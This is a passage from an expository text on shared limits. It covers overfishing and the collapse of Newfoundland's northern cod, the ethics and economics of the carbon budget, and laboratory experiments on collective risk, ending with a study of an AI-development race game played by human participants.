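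If running a boat for a year costs as much as 600 tonnes of fish sell for, boats keep joining until there are 160 and each only covers its costs. The stock is in no danger, but 80 boats would have made a combined profit worth 16,000 tonnes of fish a year. If better engines cut the cost to the value of 200 tonnes, boats keep joining until there are 320, which together catch no more than 80 would.

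A loss of 2.5 tonnes is a harm on the baseline most philosophers use, because it makes identifiable people worse off than if the newcomer had stayed away. One could reply that every new competitor does this, as when a second baker takes customers from the first. That is a fair defence of the first eighty boats, because each adds more fish than it costs to run. It does not cover boat 101, which costs 600 tonnes' worth of fish to run but adds only 497.5 tonnes, so its arrival leaves the fleet as a whole poorer.

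These losses do not depend on a collapse threshold. In Gordon's equations, the fish population falls in a straight line as the catch rises, and total landings climb towards a ceiling without declining. Parent and colleagues show that the biologist Milner Schaefer added population growth over time to the model three years later. Gordon's argument later led governments to hand out tradable catch quotas. A tax on landings could also keep boats out, though economists have debated the choice between taxes and caps mainly for carbon emissions.

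### When the limit is uncertain

Nobody can count the fish, so *r* and *K* are estimates. If the true growth rate in the example is 0.3 and not 0.4, the stock can replace at most 75,000 tonnes a year, and a sustained annual catch of 90,000 tonnes destroys it. One could weigh the extra fish against the chance of collapse and choose the catch with the best average outcome. In 1952 the economist Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed a more cautious rule, the safe minimum standard, which requires users to avoid the critical zone, where depletion becomes impossible or too expensive to reverse. Richard Bishop's 1978 version makes an exception when the cost to society of avoiding that zone is unacceptably large.

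Under this rule the boats would stay below 75,000 tonnes, even if most scientists thought the higher figure was right. Catching too little is a much less serious mistake than catching too much, because fish left in the water can breed and the fleet can catch many of them later, whereas a collapsed stock may not recover. The rule also requires whoever wants the larger catch to show that the losses from caution are too great, without requiring the others to prove that the larger catch is dangerous.

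Bishop's rule makes an exception when the cost is "unacceptably large" but gives no figure for that, so a government under pressure to save jobs can always say that a cut in the catch would cost too much. Canada's government did much the same with the northern cod.

### Northern cod

People have fished northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador for about five centuries, and researchers still disagree about how much fishing the stock could bear. According to *Five centuries of cod catches in Eastern Canada* (2021), boats took 100,000 to 200,000 tonnes a year until the 1950s. Holm, Hayes and Nicholls (2022) reply in *Comment on 'Five centuries of cod catches in eastern Canada'* that catches were substantially higher for much of that time. A federal commission thought that 300,000 tonnes a year had been sustainable between 1902 and 1958, as Emery reported in *The Northern Cod Crisis* (1992),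 a briefing for Canada's Parliament. Nobody argues that the 1968 catch of about 800,000 tonnes was sustainable. European trawlers took much of it, and by 1978 the harvest had dropped to under 140,000 tonnes.

Quotas existed from 1973 but at first did not limit the catch. The quota for 1974 was 657,000 tonnes, and boats caught about 372,000. In 1977 Canada claimed control of the waters out to 200 nautical miles, which held about 95 to 97 per cent of the stock. The government later aimed for boats to take roughly 16 per cent of the catchable fish each year. Quotas rose to 266,000 tonnes by 1984, and an official task force had predicted that the Canadian share alone would reach 400,000 by 1987.

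Meeting a target of 16 per cent requires an accurate estimate of the stock. In January 1989 government scientists concluded that the stock was about two-thirds of the size they had estimated in 1987, and that the quota would have to fall to 125,000 tonnes to meet the target. The minister set it at 235,000 tonnes to "minimize job losses" and keep the stock near its present size. If 125,000 tonnes was 16 per cent of the catchable fish, the total was about 780,000 tonnes, and the minister's quota was 30 per cent of it. That year's catch, including foreign boats, came to 253,000 tonnes. Ignorance of the stock's size largely explains the quotas up to 1988, but not the 1989 quota.

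In 1990 a review panel under Leslie Harris urged an immediate cut. The minister accepted its principles but refused a further reduction that year because of the hardship it would cause. In February 1992 the government lowered the quota to 120,000 tonnes. In June an international meeting of fisheries scientists put the prudent catch at 50,000, and on 2 July the government closed the fishery for two years. Emery gives the spawning stock as 1.6 million tonnes thirty years before the closure and about 400,000 in 1988. By July 1992 it was down to between 72,000 and 110,000. About 30,000 people were put out of work, according to Heritage Newfoundland and Labrador's *Cod Moratorium*.

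Fishermen in small boats near the coast openly doubted the official view of the stock for years, as their catch fell from 113,000 tonnes in 1982 to 72,000 in 1986. Over the same years the offshore catch rose from 117,000 to 179,000 tonnes, helped by trawlers that could work the dense shoals in which cod gather to spawn. The offshore fleet therefore did not see the decline that the coastal fishermen saw. The Harris panel warned that heavy investment in boats and gear can hide how hard a fleet is fishing.

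Schrank and Roy recall that people at first blamed the environment, since the water had turned unusually cold and there were more seals, though overfishing was also suggested from the start. The evidence for overfishing is stronger. In *Why do fish stocks collapse?*, Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman looked at six collapsed Canadian cod populations and found no sign that the crucial generations of young fish had been smaller than earlier ones. They calculated that their method would almost certainly have detected a 20 per cent fall. In *Hypotheses for the decline of cod in the North Atlantic*, the same three researchers compared 20 cod stocks and found very heavy fishing in the years before each collapse. They also found that even small numbers of spawners could produce plenty of replacements, so the stocks had not become too small to breed successfully.

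Responsibility was harder to settle than the cause. European boats kept fishing just outside the 200-mile line despite an international ban, and Canada blamed them for part of the decline. The European Community answered that a ban made no sense while Canada was fishing the same stock inside the line. The Harris panel suggested that Canada might join the fishing outside the line. It argued that the Europeans were already taking every fish they could there, so Canadian boats could do no further harm and might make the trip less profitable for everybody. A torturer uses the same excuse when he says that his victim would have felt the same without him. John Crosbie, the fisheries minister who announced the closure, told an angry crowd, "I didn't take the fish from the God damned water". That was true, but the fishermen could have replied that they had not set the quotas.

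The closure was planned for two years but lasted 32. The government reopened the commercial fishery in 2024 with a quota of 18,000 tonnes, then raised it to 38,000 in 2025 and 59,000 in 2026, according to SeafoodSource's *Canada increases Northern cod quota by 55 percent*. Whether the stock has recovered depends partly on where the thresholds are set. The main one is the limit reference point, below which Canada classes a stock as critical. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2025* (2025) put that limit at 40 per cent of the spawning stock that would give the largest sustainable catch, and contained no upper threshold. Fisheries and Oceans Canada (2026) then estimated the spawning stock at 2.3 times the limit, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 3.7, and a 70 per cent chance that it was above an upper threshold marking the "healthy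 zone".

Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn't Mean Recovery* attributes the better rating largely to changes in these reference points, including a lower limit, rather than to many more cod. Oceans North (2026), another conservation group, had asked the government to hold the total taken by all kinds of fishing at 42,867 tonnes until growth had lasted longer. The scientists' margin of error gives some support to that request.

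### Users who set a limit themselves

According to Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990), Hardin's account had become the most widely accepted explanation of why people overuse what they hold in common. Ciriacy-Wantrup and Bishop had objected that institutions built on common property had managed resources well since prehistoric times. Ostrom collected much of the best-known evidence for that view in *Governing the Commons*.

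One of her cases is Törbel, a village in the Swiss Alps whose people share a summer pasture. A 1517 rule forbade any villager to send more cows up the mountain than he could feed through the winter, so the supply of hay limited the herd. A local official fined anyone who broke the rule and kept half the fine, which gave him a good reason to enforce it. At Alanya in Turkey, about a hundred fishermen had been fighting over the best spots. After years of trial and error, they agreed on a list of named fishing sites, drew lots for them each September, and moved one site along every day so that everyone got a turn at the good ones. A fisherman would notice at once if someone else was at his site.

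These cases refute Hardin's claim that herdsmen are locked into ruin unless someone outside forces them to stop. But Alanya's rules settled who fished where and did not cap the catch. Ostrom also described failures, such as the Turkish port of Bodrum, where newcomers kept arriving and the fishermen never agreed on rules. Her successes mostly involve people who live close together, expect to stay, and can see what their neighbours are doing. The cod fishery supported some 31,000 jobs and drew trawlers from several countries, but it was not an example of Hardin's open pasture either, at least after 1977. A government had the power to limit nearly the whole catch, which is roughly the remedy Hardin wanted, and it set the limit too high.

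Even where an agreement is possible, somebody has to start it. The philosopher Baylor Johnson argues that users should do so as part of a general duty to promote the common good. Kahn thinks they have a stronger reason, the duty not to harm. People who put on a firework display must take precautions because they might injure somebody, and she thinks people who graze a common must do the same because they might help to ruin it. The herders in her example live off their sheep, so nobody can reasonably ask them to remove the flock, but it is reasonable to ask them to help set a shared limit. On this view users owe more than bystanders do, and even someone who rejects any general duty to do good can accept it.

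Marion Hourdequin holds that each user should also cut back alone. Kahn doubts that this is the best precaution. If one of the 110 boats halves its catch, the total falls to 109,500 tonnes and the stock still collapses. If all 110 agree to cut their catch by a tenth, the total is 99,000 tonnes and a large stock survives. A skipper acting alone would also struggle to know how much to catch, because an equal share may be unfair to someone with more children or no other trade. Cutting back alone can still help if it persuades others to follow, which Kahn counts as working towards an agreement.

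Kahn limits the duty, so users need do nothing if the commons can easily bear the present use and that use is unlikely to grow, and a parent with small children owes less time than someone with none. The hardest objection is that the effort may be futile. Kahn answers that one proposal can matter a great deal in a small group of herders. For large and uncooperative groups, she relies partly on Kagan's argument that a small chance of making a large difference is reason enough to act. Budolfson's reply applies here too, because one Newfoundland skipper had almost no chance of bringing the European fleets to an agreement. He had a better chance of influencing his own government, which controlled nearly all of the stock. Coastal fishermen tried to do this in the 1980s by challenging the government's figures.

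## The carbon budget: a fixed allowance that runs out

Forests and oceans absorb part of the carbon dioxide people emit, but a large share stays in the air for centuries. Unlike a fish population, which can replace a small enough catch, the atmosphere's room for carbon dioxide will not recover within the lifetime of anyone now alive. The limit is therefore a stock limit, like that of the pond that received mercury.

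Methane, another greenhouse gas, breaks down within about a decade, so it is more like the ordinary waste in the pond. According to *Cumulative Carbon and Just Allocation of the Carbon Commons* (2013), governments could put off controlling methane for two centuries and still get the full benefit within a few decades of starting, but they cannot do this with carbon dioxide.

### Why the total matters

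The physicist Myles Allen and his colleagues gave the idea its best-known form in *Warming Caused by Cumulative Carbon Emissions towards the Trillionth Tonne* (2009). They found that the peak warming from carbon dioxide depends on how much people emit in total and hardly at all on when they emit it. As the gas builds up, each extra tonne in the air traps slightly less heat than the one before. But oceans and forests absorb a smaller fraction of later emissions, so more of each later tonne stays in the air. These effects roughly cancel, so warming rises in nearly a straight line with total emissions.

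When emissions stop, the temperature stays at about the level it has reached. The oceans keep absorbing carbon dioxide, which by itself would cool the surface, but they also absorb less and less heat as they warm.

Scientists' central estimate is now 0.45 °C of warming per trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Allen and his colleagues expected about 2 °C of warming from a trillion tonnes of carbon, which is equivalent to about 3.67 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Under the current estimate, that amount would cause about 1.65 °C of warming (0.45 × 3.67), before counting other gases.

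In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments agreed to try to limit warming to 1.5 °C above late nineteenth-century levels. The remaining carbon budget is the amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit without passing that limit. Human activity had warmed the planet by an average of 1.24 °C over 2016 to 2025, and scientists expect changes in other pollutants to add about 0.10 °C. That leaves 0.16 °C for carbon dioxide. Every 1,000 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide causes about 0.45 °C of warming, so the budget was about 356 gigatonnes, counted from the middle of that decade. People had emitted about 213 gigatonnes of this by the end of 2025, and thawing permafrost and similar effects account for about 7 more. The remainder is about 136 gigatonnes, close to the published estimate of 130 for the start of 2026.

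In November 2026, the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* estimated the remaining budget at 150 gigatonnes and the year's emissions at 43.3 gigatonnes. At that rate, the budget would last less than four years. If global emissions halved immediately, it would last about seven.

These figures are less exact than they look. The estimate of 130 gigatonnes gives only a 50 per cent chance of staying below 1.5 °C. For an 83 per cent chance, Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) gives 30 gigatonnes, which the world was due to use up during 2026. Depending on how far other pollutants are cut, the estimate could also rise or fall by about 200 gigatonnes, more than the whole remaining budget. Anyone who quotes a carbon budget has therefore chosen a temperature limit and a probability of staying below it. Anyone who proposes a budget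 for the risk of an AI catastrophe must likewise choose a limit and a probability of staying within it.

People can also exceed this budget and, in principle, later remove some of the excess carbon dioxide from the air. The United Nations Environment Programme now considers it unavoidable that warming will pass 1.5 °C, according to the Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). On the lowest path in its report, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8 °C around mid-century, and returning to 1.5 °C requires removing about 320 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide. This assumes that removing a tonne cools the planet about as much as emitting it warmed the planet, which seems to hold for a small overshoot but less well for a large one. Removal technology also operates at far too small a scale at present. The Global Carbon Project estimates that each year, methods other than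 conventional ones such as planting trees offset less than thirty minutes of fossil emissions.

### Competing with one's great-grandchildren

The philosopher Henry Shue built a moral argument on the budget, pointing out that everyone who will ever live shares it. His *Share Benefits and Burdens Equitably* calls carbon emissions "zero-sum globally", because a tonne that one person emits is a tonne that nobody else can. *Les droits humains, le changement climatique et la billionième tonne* (Shue 2015, the French version of a paper from 2011) applies this to his own flights across the Atlantic, each of which uses up part of the budget that somebody else could have used. On this view, people alive now are competing for the budget with future generations, including their own great-grandchildren.

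Shue thinks this violates the rights of later people. In his account, rights exist to protect people from serious dangers they cannot fend off themselves, and later generations have no defence against what earlier ones put into the air. He follows the philosopher Simon Caney in holding that climate change threatens the rights to life, health and subsistence.

Shue (2015) argues in *Last Opportunities* that a duty to someone can begin before that person exists, in reply to the objection that people who do not exist yet cannot have rights. Suppose a man needs 25 years to save for a daughter's education, and she will start university at 21. He has to start saving about four years before her birth. If he waits until she is born, he can no longer respect her right. Sea level rise poses the same problem over a much longer period, because today's emissions can commit the oceans to centuries of rising.

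A harder objection concerns the baseline for judging harm. Different energy policies lead people to move, meet and have children at different times, so after two centuries almost nobody alive would have existed under another policy. If a woman loses her home to the sea in 2200, another policy would not have made her better off, because she would not have existed. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, which Parfit did most to make known. By the definition of direct harm used so far, the emitters of 2026 may not have harmed her. Shue doubts that the problem changes what anyone ought to do, and says it affects at most how we explain our judgments. His appeal to rights helps here, because the test is then whether she has what she is entitled to as a human being, whoever she turns out to be.

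Kernohan doubted that a resident's right to clean air could put a duty on any particular driver. Shue mostly avoids that difficulty because he addresses governments. He wants them to build institutions that cross borders and last for generations, which no driver could do alone.

Shue also argues that excessive emissions do harm both by making the climate worse and by using up the part of the budget that poor people need while they still depend on fossil fuels. He concludes that with a zero-sum budget "the unfair is unfailingly harmful", because anyone who takes more than a fair share leaves less for those who need it.

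### A line on a slope

One gigatonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.00045 °C, whether people emit it just before or just after the budget reaches zero. The bacteria in the pond died at unit 101, but warming rises steadily through 1.5 °C, which is a limit that governments chose.

One person's emissions use up another's allowance only if people keep to the carbon budget, so emissions become closer to zero-sum as governments enforce it better. Once somebody burns a barrel of oil, nobody else can burn it, but the atmosphere can always take in another tonne of carbon dioxide. A flight today therefore does not physically prevent a great-granddaughter's flight, and if she flies too, both flights add to the warming. If governments enforced the budget strictly, a rich person's holiday flight would reduce the fuel a poor household could burn for cooking. If they ignore it, the household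 can still burn its fuel, and the harm from the flight is the extra warming.

Shue accepts that the limit is a choice, and that it could move if people changed their minds about which warming is dangerous or how much risk to take, or if scientists learned more. He also says that damage began well below 2 °C, the limit he was discussing, and that setting the limit there is a concession to the political power of the fossil fuel industry. His basic principle, to do no avoidable harm, does not need a budget. According to the Mail & Guardian, the UN report estimates that five more years of emissions at the current level, or about 200 gigatonnes, would raise peak warming by around 0.1 °C. That warming would do damage wherever the official limit is set.

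The curve may also have sharp thresholds. An ice sheet can reach a point after which it keeps melting even if warming stops. In 2015 Shue wrote that the West Antarctic Ice Sheet had most likely already passed such a point, and that its meltwater would raise the sea by about three metres. He feared that emissions might also disrupt the Atlantic circulation, which carries warm water north, and that the last chance to prevent this might come soon, at a date nobody knows.

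If nobody knows where a threshold lies, decision-makers see the risk of crossing it rise gradually. Suppose an ice sheet will collapse at some level of warming between 1.5 and 3 °C, and every level in that range is equally likely. Another 200 gigatonnes warms the planet by 0.09 °C, which raises the chance of collapse by 0.09/1.5, or 6 percentage points. One more gigatonne raises it by 0.03 percentage points. Like Kagan's shopper, whoever emits that gigatonne has a small chance of setting off a large harm. The possibility of a jump therefore raises the expected harm from every tonne, but it doesn't make 1.5 °C a sharp limit.

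### "Enough, and as good"

In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke argued that a man who gathers apples or farms unowned land comes to own them through his work, at least where there is "enough, and as good, left in common for others". His example of harmless taking was a man drinking from a river. Even if he takes a long drink, the next person still has a whole river of the same water and no reason to complain.

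Peter Singer applied this condition to the atmosphere in *One World* (2002). He imagines a village where everyone pours waste down a giant sink. Some people pour in far more than others, but nobody minds as long as the sink drains, because each leaves enough and as good for the rest. When the sink begins to back up, the heavy users no longer do. Singer thought that the rich countries had used the atmosphere in the same way, and that the poor ones could no longer follow them without seriously harming everybody.

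Nozick's regress, outlined in the first section, is a problem for this use of Locke. Suppose countries use a budget of 150 gigatonnes one at a time, and each of the first ten emits 15. Call the first country A and the last few W, X, Y and Z.

1. Z arrives eleventh and finds nothing left. Y emitted the last 15 gigatonnes, so Y did not leave enough and as good, and Y broke Locke's condition.
2. Y was therefore not free to emit, although 15 gigatonnes remained when it arrived. Y lost this freedom because X, just before, had left only one portion. So X made Y worse off, and X broke the condition too.
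3. X was therefore not free to emit either, and W had put it in that position by leaving only two portions.
4. The same reasoning applies to every earlier country, back to A, which emitted when 150 gigatonnes were available.

The regress works only if losing permission to take something makes a person worse off, just as finding nothing left would. Nozick took the argument to show that Locke's condition is too strict if it protects everyone's chance to become an owner. His weaker version protects only people's ability to use things. If Y fences the last field, Z can no longer own a field but can still cross Y's land or earn a wage there, so Z may have no complaint, and without one the regress doesn't start.

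This way out does not work for carbon dioxide, because emitting uses up the budget and Z cannot keep using it as one might keep crossing a field. Y has therefore violated even the weaker condition, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to A, as before.

Nozick also had a weaker condition, which allows someone to take a resource if others end up no worse off overall than if nobody had been able to take it for themselves. Takers can meet it by paying compensation. Early emitters could argue that they met it because burning coal paid for railways, vaccines and eventually solar panels. That is a good answer to someone born in Britain in 2026, but a poor one to a farmer in a river delta who has never had electricity and is losing her land to the sea. Under the weaker condition, then, early emitters wronged her unless somebody compensates her, whereas under the strict condition they wronged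 everyone who came after them.

The regress also needs a first person for whom nothing is left, and on a graded curve there is no such person. If every tonne does some damage, A's emissions harm people directly and there is no need to work back from Z. In the pond example, where total damage was *x*²/100, each unit added more damage than the one before. But once all 100 units are in the water, removing the January unit cuts the damage from 100 to 98.01, and so does removing the December unit. Likewise, if the others emit the same amounts whatever A does, A's gigatonne makes as much difference to the final damage as Y's. A's emissions were harmful, but only in proportion to their size, which is easier to accept than Nozick's conclusion that A had no right to emit at all.

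### Sharing what is left

With about 8.3 billion people in the world, 150 gigatonnes is about 18 tonnes each. Current emissions average a little over 5 tonnes per person a year.

The simplest rule gives everyone an equal share. Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain proposed it in 1991, arguing that the atmosphere belongs to all human beings in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Justice* describes several versions, which differ mainly in how they treat past emissions. Eric Neumayer would subtract a country's earlier emissions from its quota. Singer would ignore them and divide only what remains. Aubrey Meyer would let heavy emitters start above an equal share and come down to it gradually.

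The choice between these versions matters more than their shared idea of equality. A country of 60 million people would get about 1.1 gigatonnes under Singer's version. If it had already emitted 20 gigatonnes more than an equal share, Neumayer's version would leave it almost 19 gigatonnes in debt.

Critics of equal shares question whether emissions matter in themselves. Suppose two families live equally well, one on coal power and the other on solar panels. The second emits far less but seems to have no grounds for complaint. People want warmth, light and transport, and the gas is only a by-product. Tim Hayward argued along these lines, as did Caney in *Just Emissions*. Caney and others also object to dividing up one good in isolation, because they think fairness concerns everything people have.

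Dividing the budget equally among people alive today gives each person 18 tonnes but leaves nothing for anyone born later. If the budget must also cover the next 8.3 billion people, the share falls to 9 tonnes, and it keeps falling as more people are born.

Shue's own rule puts emissions that people need to live, such as those from cooking, ahead of luxury emissions, such as those from holiday flights. He argues that if governments make everyone buy permits to emit, they must not price poor people out of fuel that they cannot yet replace. He would consider giving some permits away for this reason.

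Emissions sufficientarians, who hold that justice requires everyone to have enough emissions for a decent life, can object to assigning emission rights by budget at all. Suppose a decent life without clean energy takes one tonne a year. A baby with an equal share of 18 tonnes would use it up by age 18. Under the budget, she would then have to stop cooking, although she would need to eat as much as before. Sufficientarians can argue that her right to emit comes from her need, so it does not expire when global emissions reach a set total.

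But enough people emitting what they need could still cause floods and crop failures that deprive others of what they need. Hayward's point helps resolve this conflict. The young woman needs energy, and somebody could give her an electric stove and a solar panel instead of a right to emit. Shue also wants richer countries to provide clean energy to people too poor to buy it. This makes the argument less about who may emit and more about who pays for clean energy.

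The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats who should pay for emissions cuts as a separate question from who should make them, since one country might pay for another's cuts. Under the ability-to-pay principle, richer countries should bear more of the cost. Critics object that this ignores who caused the problem. A rich country that had always run on hydropower would pay as much as an equally rich one that had burned coal for two centuries. The principle also assumes that the wealthy have a duty to help others, which some people deny. Its main advantage is that it never requires anyone to pay more than they can afford.

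### Emitters who did not know

An obvious alternative is to make polluters pay in proportion to what they emitted, but many of them did not know they were doing damage. A mill owner who burned coal in 1850 could hardly have found out, even if he had followed Vance's minimal duty to learn what one's actions contribute to. The expected harm on the evidence he had was close to zero. He is also dead, and it seems strange to make people who had no say in what he burned pay for it.

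Philosophers find it hard to say exactly when ignorance stopped being an excuse for emissions, but by the 1990s governments were negotiating climate treaties. Shue notes that emissions have grown so fast that a rising proportion of the total dates from the lifetimes of people now living, so ignorance excuses a shrinking part of the damage.

Even where ignorance excuses past emissions, Shue and others argue that countries have obligations because they benefited. A man who takes the wrong coat by mistake is not to blame, but he should give it back when he finds out. Shue thinks a nation that keeps the wealth from its early industry cannot disown the damage, because it is a continuing body whose present members inherit its roads, schools and other advantages. He says that his own life has been easier and healthier because he was born in a rich industrial country, though he never asked for the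 emissions that made this possible. On his view, a country acts unfairly if it keeps the benefits and leaves the damage to the rest of the world, whether or not it emitted more than a fair share.

But the coat still exists and can go back to its owner, whereas much of the wealth from early coal has gone, or has spread to people who remain poor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the related difficulty that if poor countries should not have to pay for what they emit while escaping poverty, then perhaps today's rich countries should not pay for what they emitted when they were poor. That seems right about blame, but it does not excuse them from paying, because they can now afford it and the people who face the worst damage often cannot. Shue treats having caused the problem, having benefited from it and being able to pay as separate reasons to pay. All three imply that the older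 industrial countries should pay, but they give different answers for a country that grew rich recently, so the choice between them matters there.

### A price or a cap

Once a government has decided how much the country may emit, it has to get people to comply. The economist Arthur Cecil Pigou proposed a tax for such cases in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). One of his examples was the damage that sparks from railway engines do to nearby woods, for which the railway pays nothing. A Pigouvian tax equals the damage that one more unit does. At the pond, where unit 100 did about 2 of damage, each household would pay 2 for every unit it tipped in. Households that could cart their waste away for less than 2 a unit would do so, and the rest would pay the tax. No official would need to know what anyone's cart cost. Spiekermann's figure of tens of dollars of damage per tonne implies a tax of tens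 of dollars on a seat from London to New York.

The alternative to a tax is to cap total emissions and issue permits that people can buy and sell. If the government knew exactly what it would cost everyone to cut emissions, a tax and a cap could produce the same result. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which is better when the government doesn't know those costs.

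Suppose that a country expects to emit 100 million tonnes a year under a tax of $60 a tonne, and that at that level of emissions one more tonne does $60 of damage. The government must choose between the tax and a cap of 100 million tonnes before it learns whether cutting emissions will cost $10 a tonne more than expected or $10 less. Each further million tonnes of emissions saves firms $1 a tonne less than the million before.

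Suppose marginal damage, the damage from one more tonne, rises steeply, by $4 with each extra million tonnes. If cutting emissions costs $10 more per tonne than expected, firms facing the $60 tax keep emitting until the last tonne saves them only $60. That happens at 110 million tonnes, where one more tonne does $100 of damage. The best total would have been 102 million tonnes, where the last tonne saves $68 and does $68 of damage. The tax therefore leaves emissions 8 million tonnes too high, while the cap leaves them 2 million too low. If cutting is $10 cheaper than expected, the errors are the same size in the other direction.

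Now suppose that marginal damage rises by only 25 cents with each extra million tonnes. The best total is then 108 million tonnes, so the tax misses it by 2 million tonnes and the cap by 8 million.

| Loss compared with the best total | Steep marginal damage | Gentle marginal damage |
|---|---|---|
| Cap at 100 million tonnes | $10 million | $40 million |
| Tax of $60 a tonne | $160 million | $2.5 million |

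Weitzman's general result compares the two slopes. Let *b* be the rate at which marginal damage rises, *c* the rate at which the saving from emitting falls, and *u* the size of the surprise about costs. The advantage of the tax over the cap is

*u*²(*c* − *b*)/(2*c*²).

With *u* = 10 and *c* = 1, this gives −150 when *b* = 4 and 37.5 when *b* = 0.25, matching the differences in the table. A cap is better when damage rises faster than savings fall, and a tax is better when savings fall faster. Uncertainty about damage doesn't affect the comparison unless it is correlated with uncertainty about costs, because firms respond to their own costs under either method.

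A year of the world's carbon dioxide emissions warms the planet by about 0.02 °C, so a tonne emitted in December does almost the same damage as one emitted in January. Many economists prefer a carbon tax for this reason. A tipping point at a known level would reverse the argument, because damage would jump there and the government would want to be sure of total emissions. A tipping point at an unknown level does not reverse it, because the risk is spread over a range of levels. Over decades, though, the errors from a badly set tax would add up, so the government would have to raise the tax whenever emissions ran ahead of the plan.

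Weitzman's reasoning therefore gives little support for treating 150 gigatonnes as a strict cap, since damage does not jump there. The better argument for a cap is political, because voters can check a published total against actual emissions more easily than they can judge whether a tax is high enough. But a government can raise a cap, or set it too high at the start, as Canada's did with its quota for northern cod.

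## Experiments in which groups share a limit

In a laboratory, researchers can set the limit, announce it or hide it, and have many groups play the same game, whereas nobody can rerun the northern cod fishery with a correct estimate of the stock to see whether the quotas would have been lower. In most of these experiments, players pay money in to prevent a loss, while fishing crews and households have to use less of the resource. The choice is much the same, because each euro a player keeps brings the group closer to the loss.

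Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008), in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, each student privately put €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account. If the account reached €120 by the end, the students kept whatever they had not paid in, and the researchers spent the account on a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fell short, a random draw decided whether everyone in the group lost the rest of their money. The chance of losing it was 90 per cent for some groups, 50 per cent for others and 10 per cent for the rest.

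A student who pays a fair share gives €2 a round and goes home with €20. The table compares that with what each student could expect if nobody paid.

| Chance of loss if the group falls short | Each keeps if all pay a fair share | Each can expect if nobody pays | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50 per cent | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10 per cent | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

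The groups facing a 10 per cent risk had no financial reason to reach the target, and those facing 50 per cent would earn the same on average whether they reached it or paid nothing. The failure of half the groups at 90 per cent needs explaining, even though success was worth five times as much as doing nothing. Part of the explanation is that doing nothing is also stable, because a student who expects the other five to pay nothing cannot reach €120 with her own €40 and may as well keep it. Whoever pays least in a group also ends up with most, which tempts each student to leave the last few euros to somebody else. If they all do, the account may stop at €118, and their payments will have bought no protection.

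In 2018, *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* repeated the 90 per cent game and added groups whose members started with different amounts, from €20 to €60. Players who started with less bore a disproportionate share of the effort.

### When only the range is known

Everybody in Milinski's game knew the target, but *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) varied what the players knew. Groups of ten students put counters into a pool, and everyone lost money if the pool held too few. Some groups knew that they needed 150 counters and that falling short would cost each player €15. Others knew the threshold but only that the loss would be between €10 and €20. A third set knew the loss but only that the threshold was between 100 and 200 counters. A fourth set knew neither exactly.

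Groups that knew the threshold generally cooperated to stay on the safe side of it, and uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference. Cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain, and *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, which reviews these experiments, describes catastrophe as all but guaranteed in that case.

Suppose ten households share a pond, and each produces 20 units of waste a year. The pond survives only if they cart away at least 100 of the 200 units. Carting costs €1 a unit, and if the pond dies, each household loses €20.

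If everyone knows the threshold and expects the others to cart ten units each, a household that skips one unit saves €1 and loses €20. Skipping all ten saves €10 and still loses €20, so selfish households will keep carting. The same is true if they know the threshold but know only that the loss is between €10 and €30, with every amount equally likely. Skipping a unit still saves €1 and costs €20 on average, and a household that dislikes risk has even more reason to cart.

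Finally, suppose the loss is known but the number of units they must cart away could be anything from 50 to 150. To be safe, they would have to cart 150 units, or 15 each. Skipping one of those units raises the pond's chance of dying by 1 percentage point. That costs the household an expected 20 cents but saves it €1, so it skips the unit and then another. The other nine households do the same, until nobody carts anything and the pond is certain to die. Each unit carted would have saved the ten households a combined €2 in expected losses, twice what it cost to cart.

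The incentive is the same as in Hardin's pasture, because a household that skips a unit bears only a tenth of the expected damage. A household that cared about its neighbours' losses as much as its own would keep carting, as Kagan's consequentialist would, but too few players in the laboratory behaved that way. Barrett and Dannenberg think this helps explain why governments agree on a collective climate goal and then act as if the danger did not exist.

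The example also shows how much uncertainty is too much for cooperation. If the threshold lies in a range *W* units wide, the last unit is worth 20/*W* euros to the household that carts it, which exceeds its €1 cost only if *W* is less than 20. A follow-up experiment, *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014), tested for such a dividing line and found that behaviour changed sharply around it. Better science may therefore do nothing for cooperation until it narrows the range enough. Narrowing the range at the pond from 100 units to 50 leaves every household with the same reason to stop carting, but narrowing it from 25 to 15 removes that reason.

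Barrett had worked out the theory for treaties in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*. When the threshold is known and the loss is large, a treaty needs no penalties, because a country that cheats brings the catastrophe on itself. When the threshold is too uncertain, countries need another incentive to comply. At the pond, a fee of just over €1 on each unit tipped in would keep the households carting, regardless of what they believed about the threshold.

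According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, players seem to cooperate more when they know that a threshold exists, but not exactly where it is, than when damage has no threshold.

### Racing a competitor

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a different pressure, the fear that a competitor will get ahead. They recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played one of two companies racing to develop a technology. In every round, each company chose either safe development, which moved it one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved it a step and a half and paid more in that round. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever was further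 ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2.

The risk fell only on winners, including players who tied for first place. A winner who had chosen the unsafe option in every round had a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of losing everything, depending on the version of the game. A winner who had chosen it in half the rounds had half that chance.

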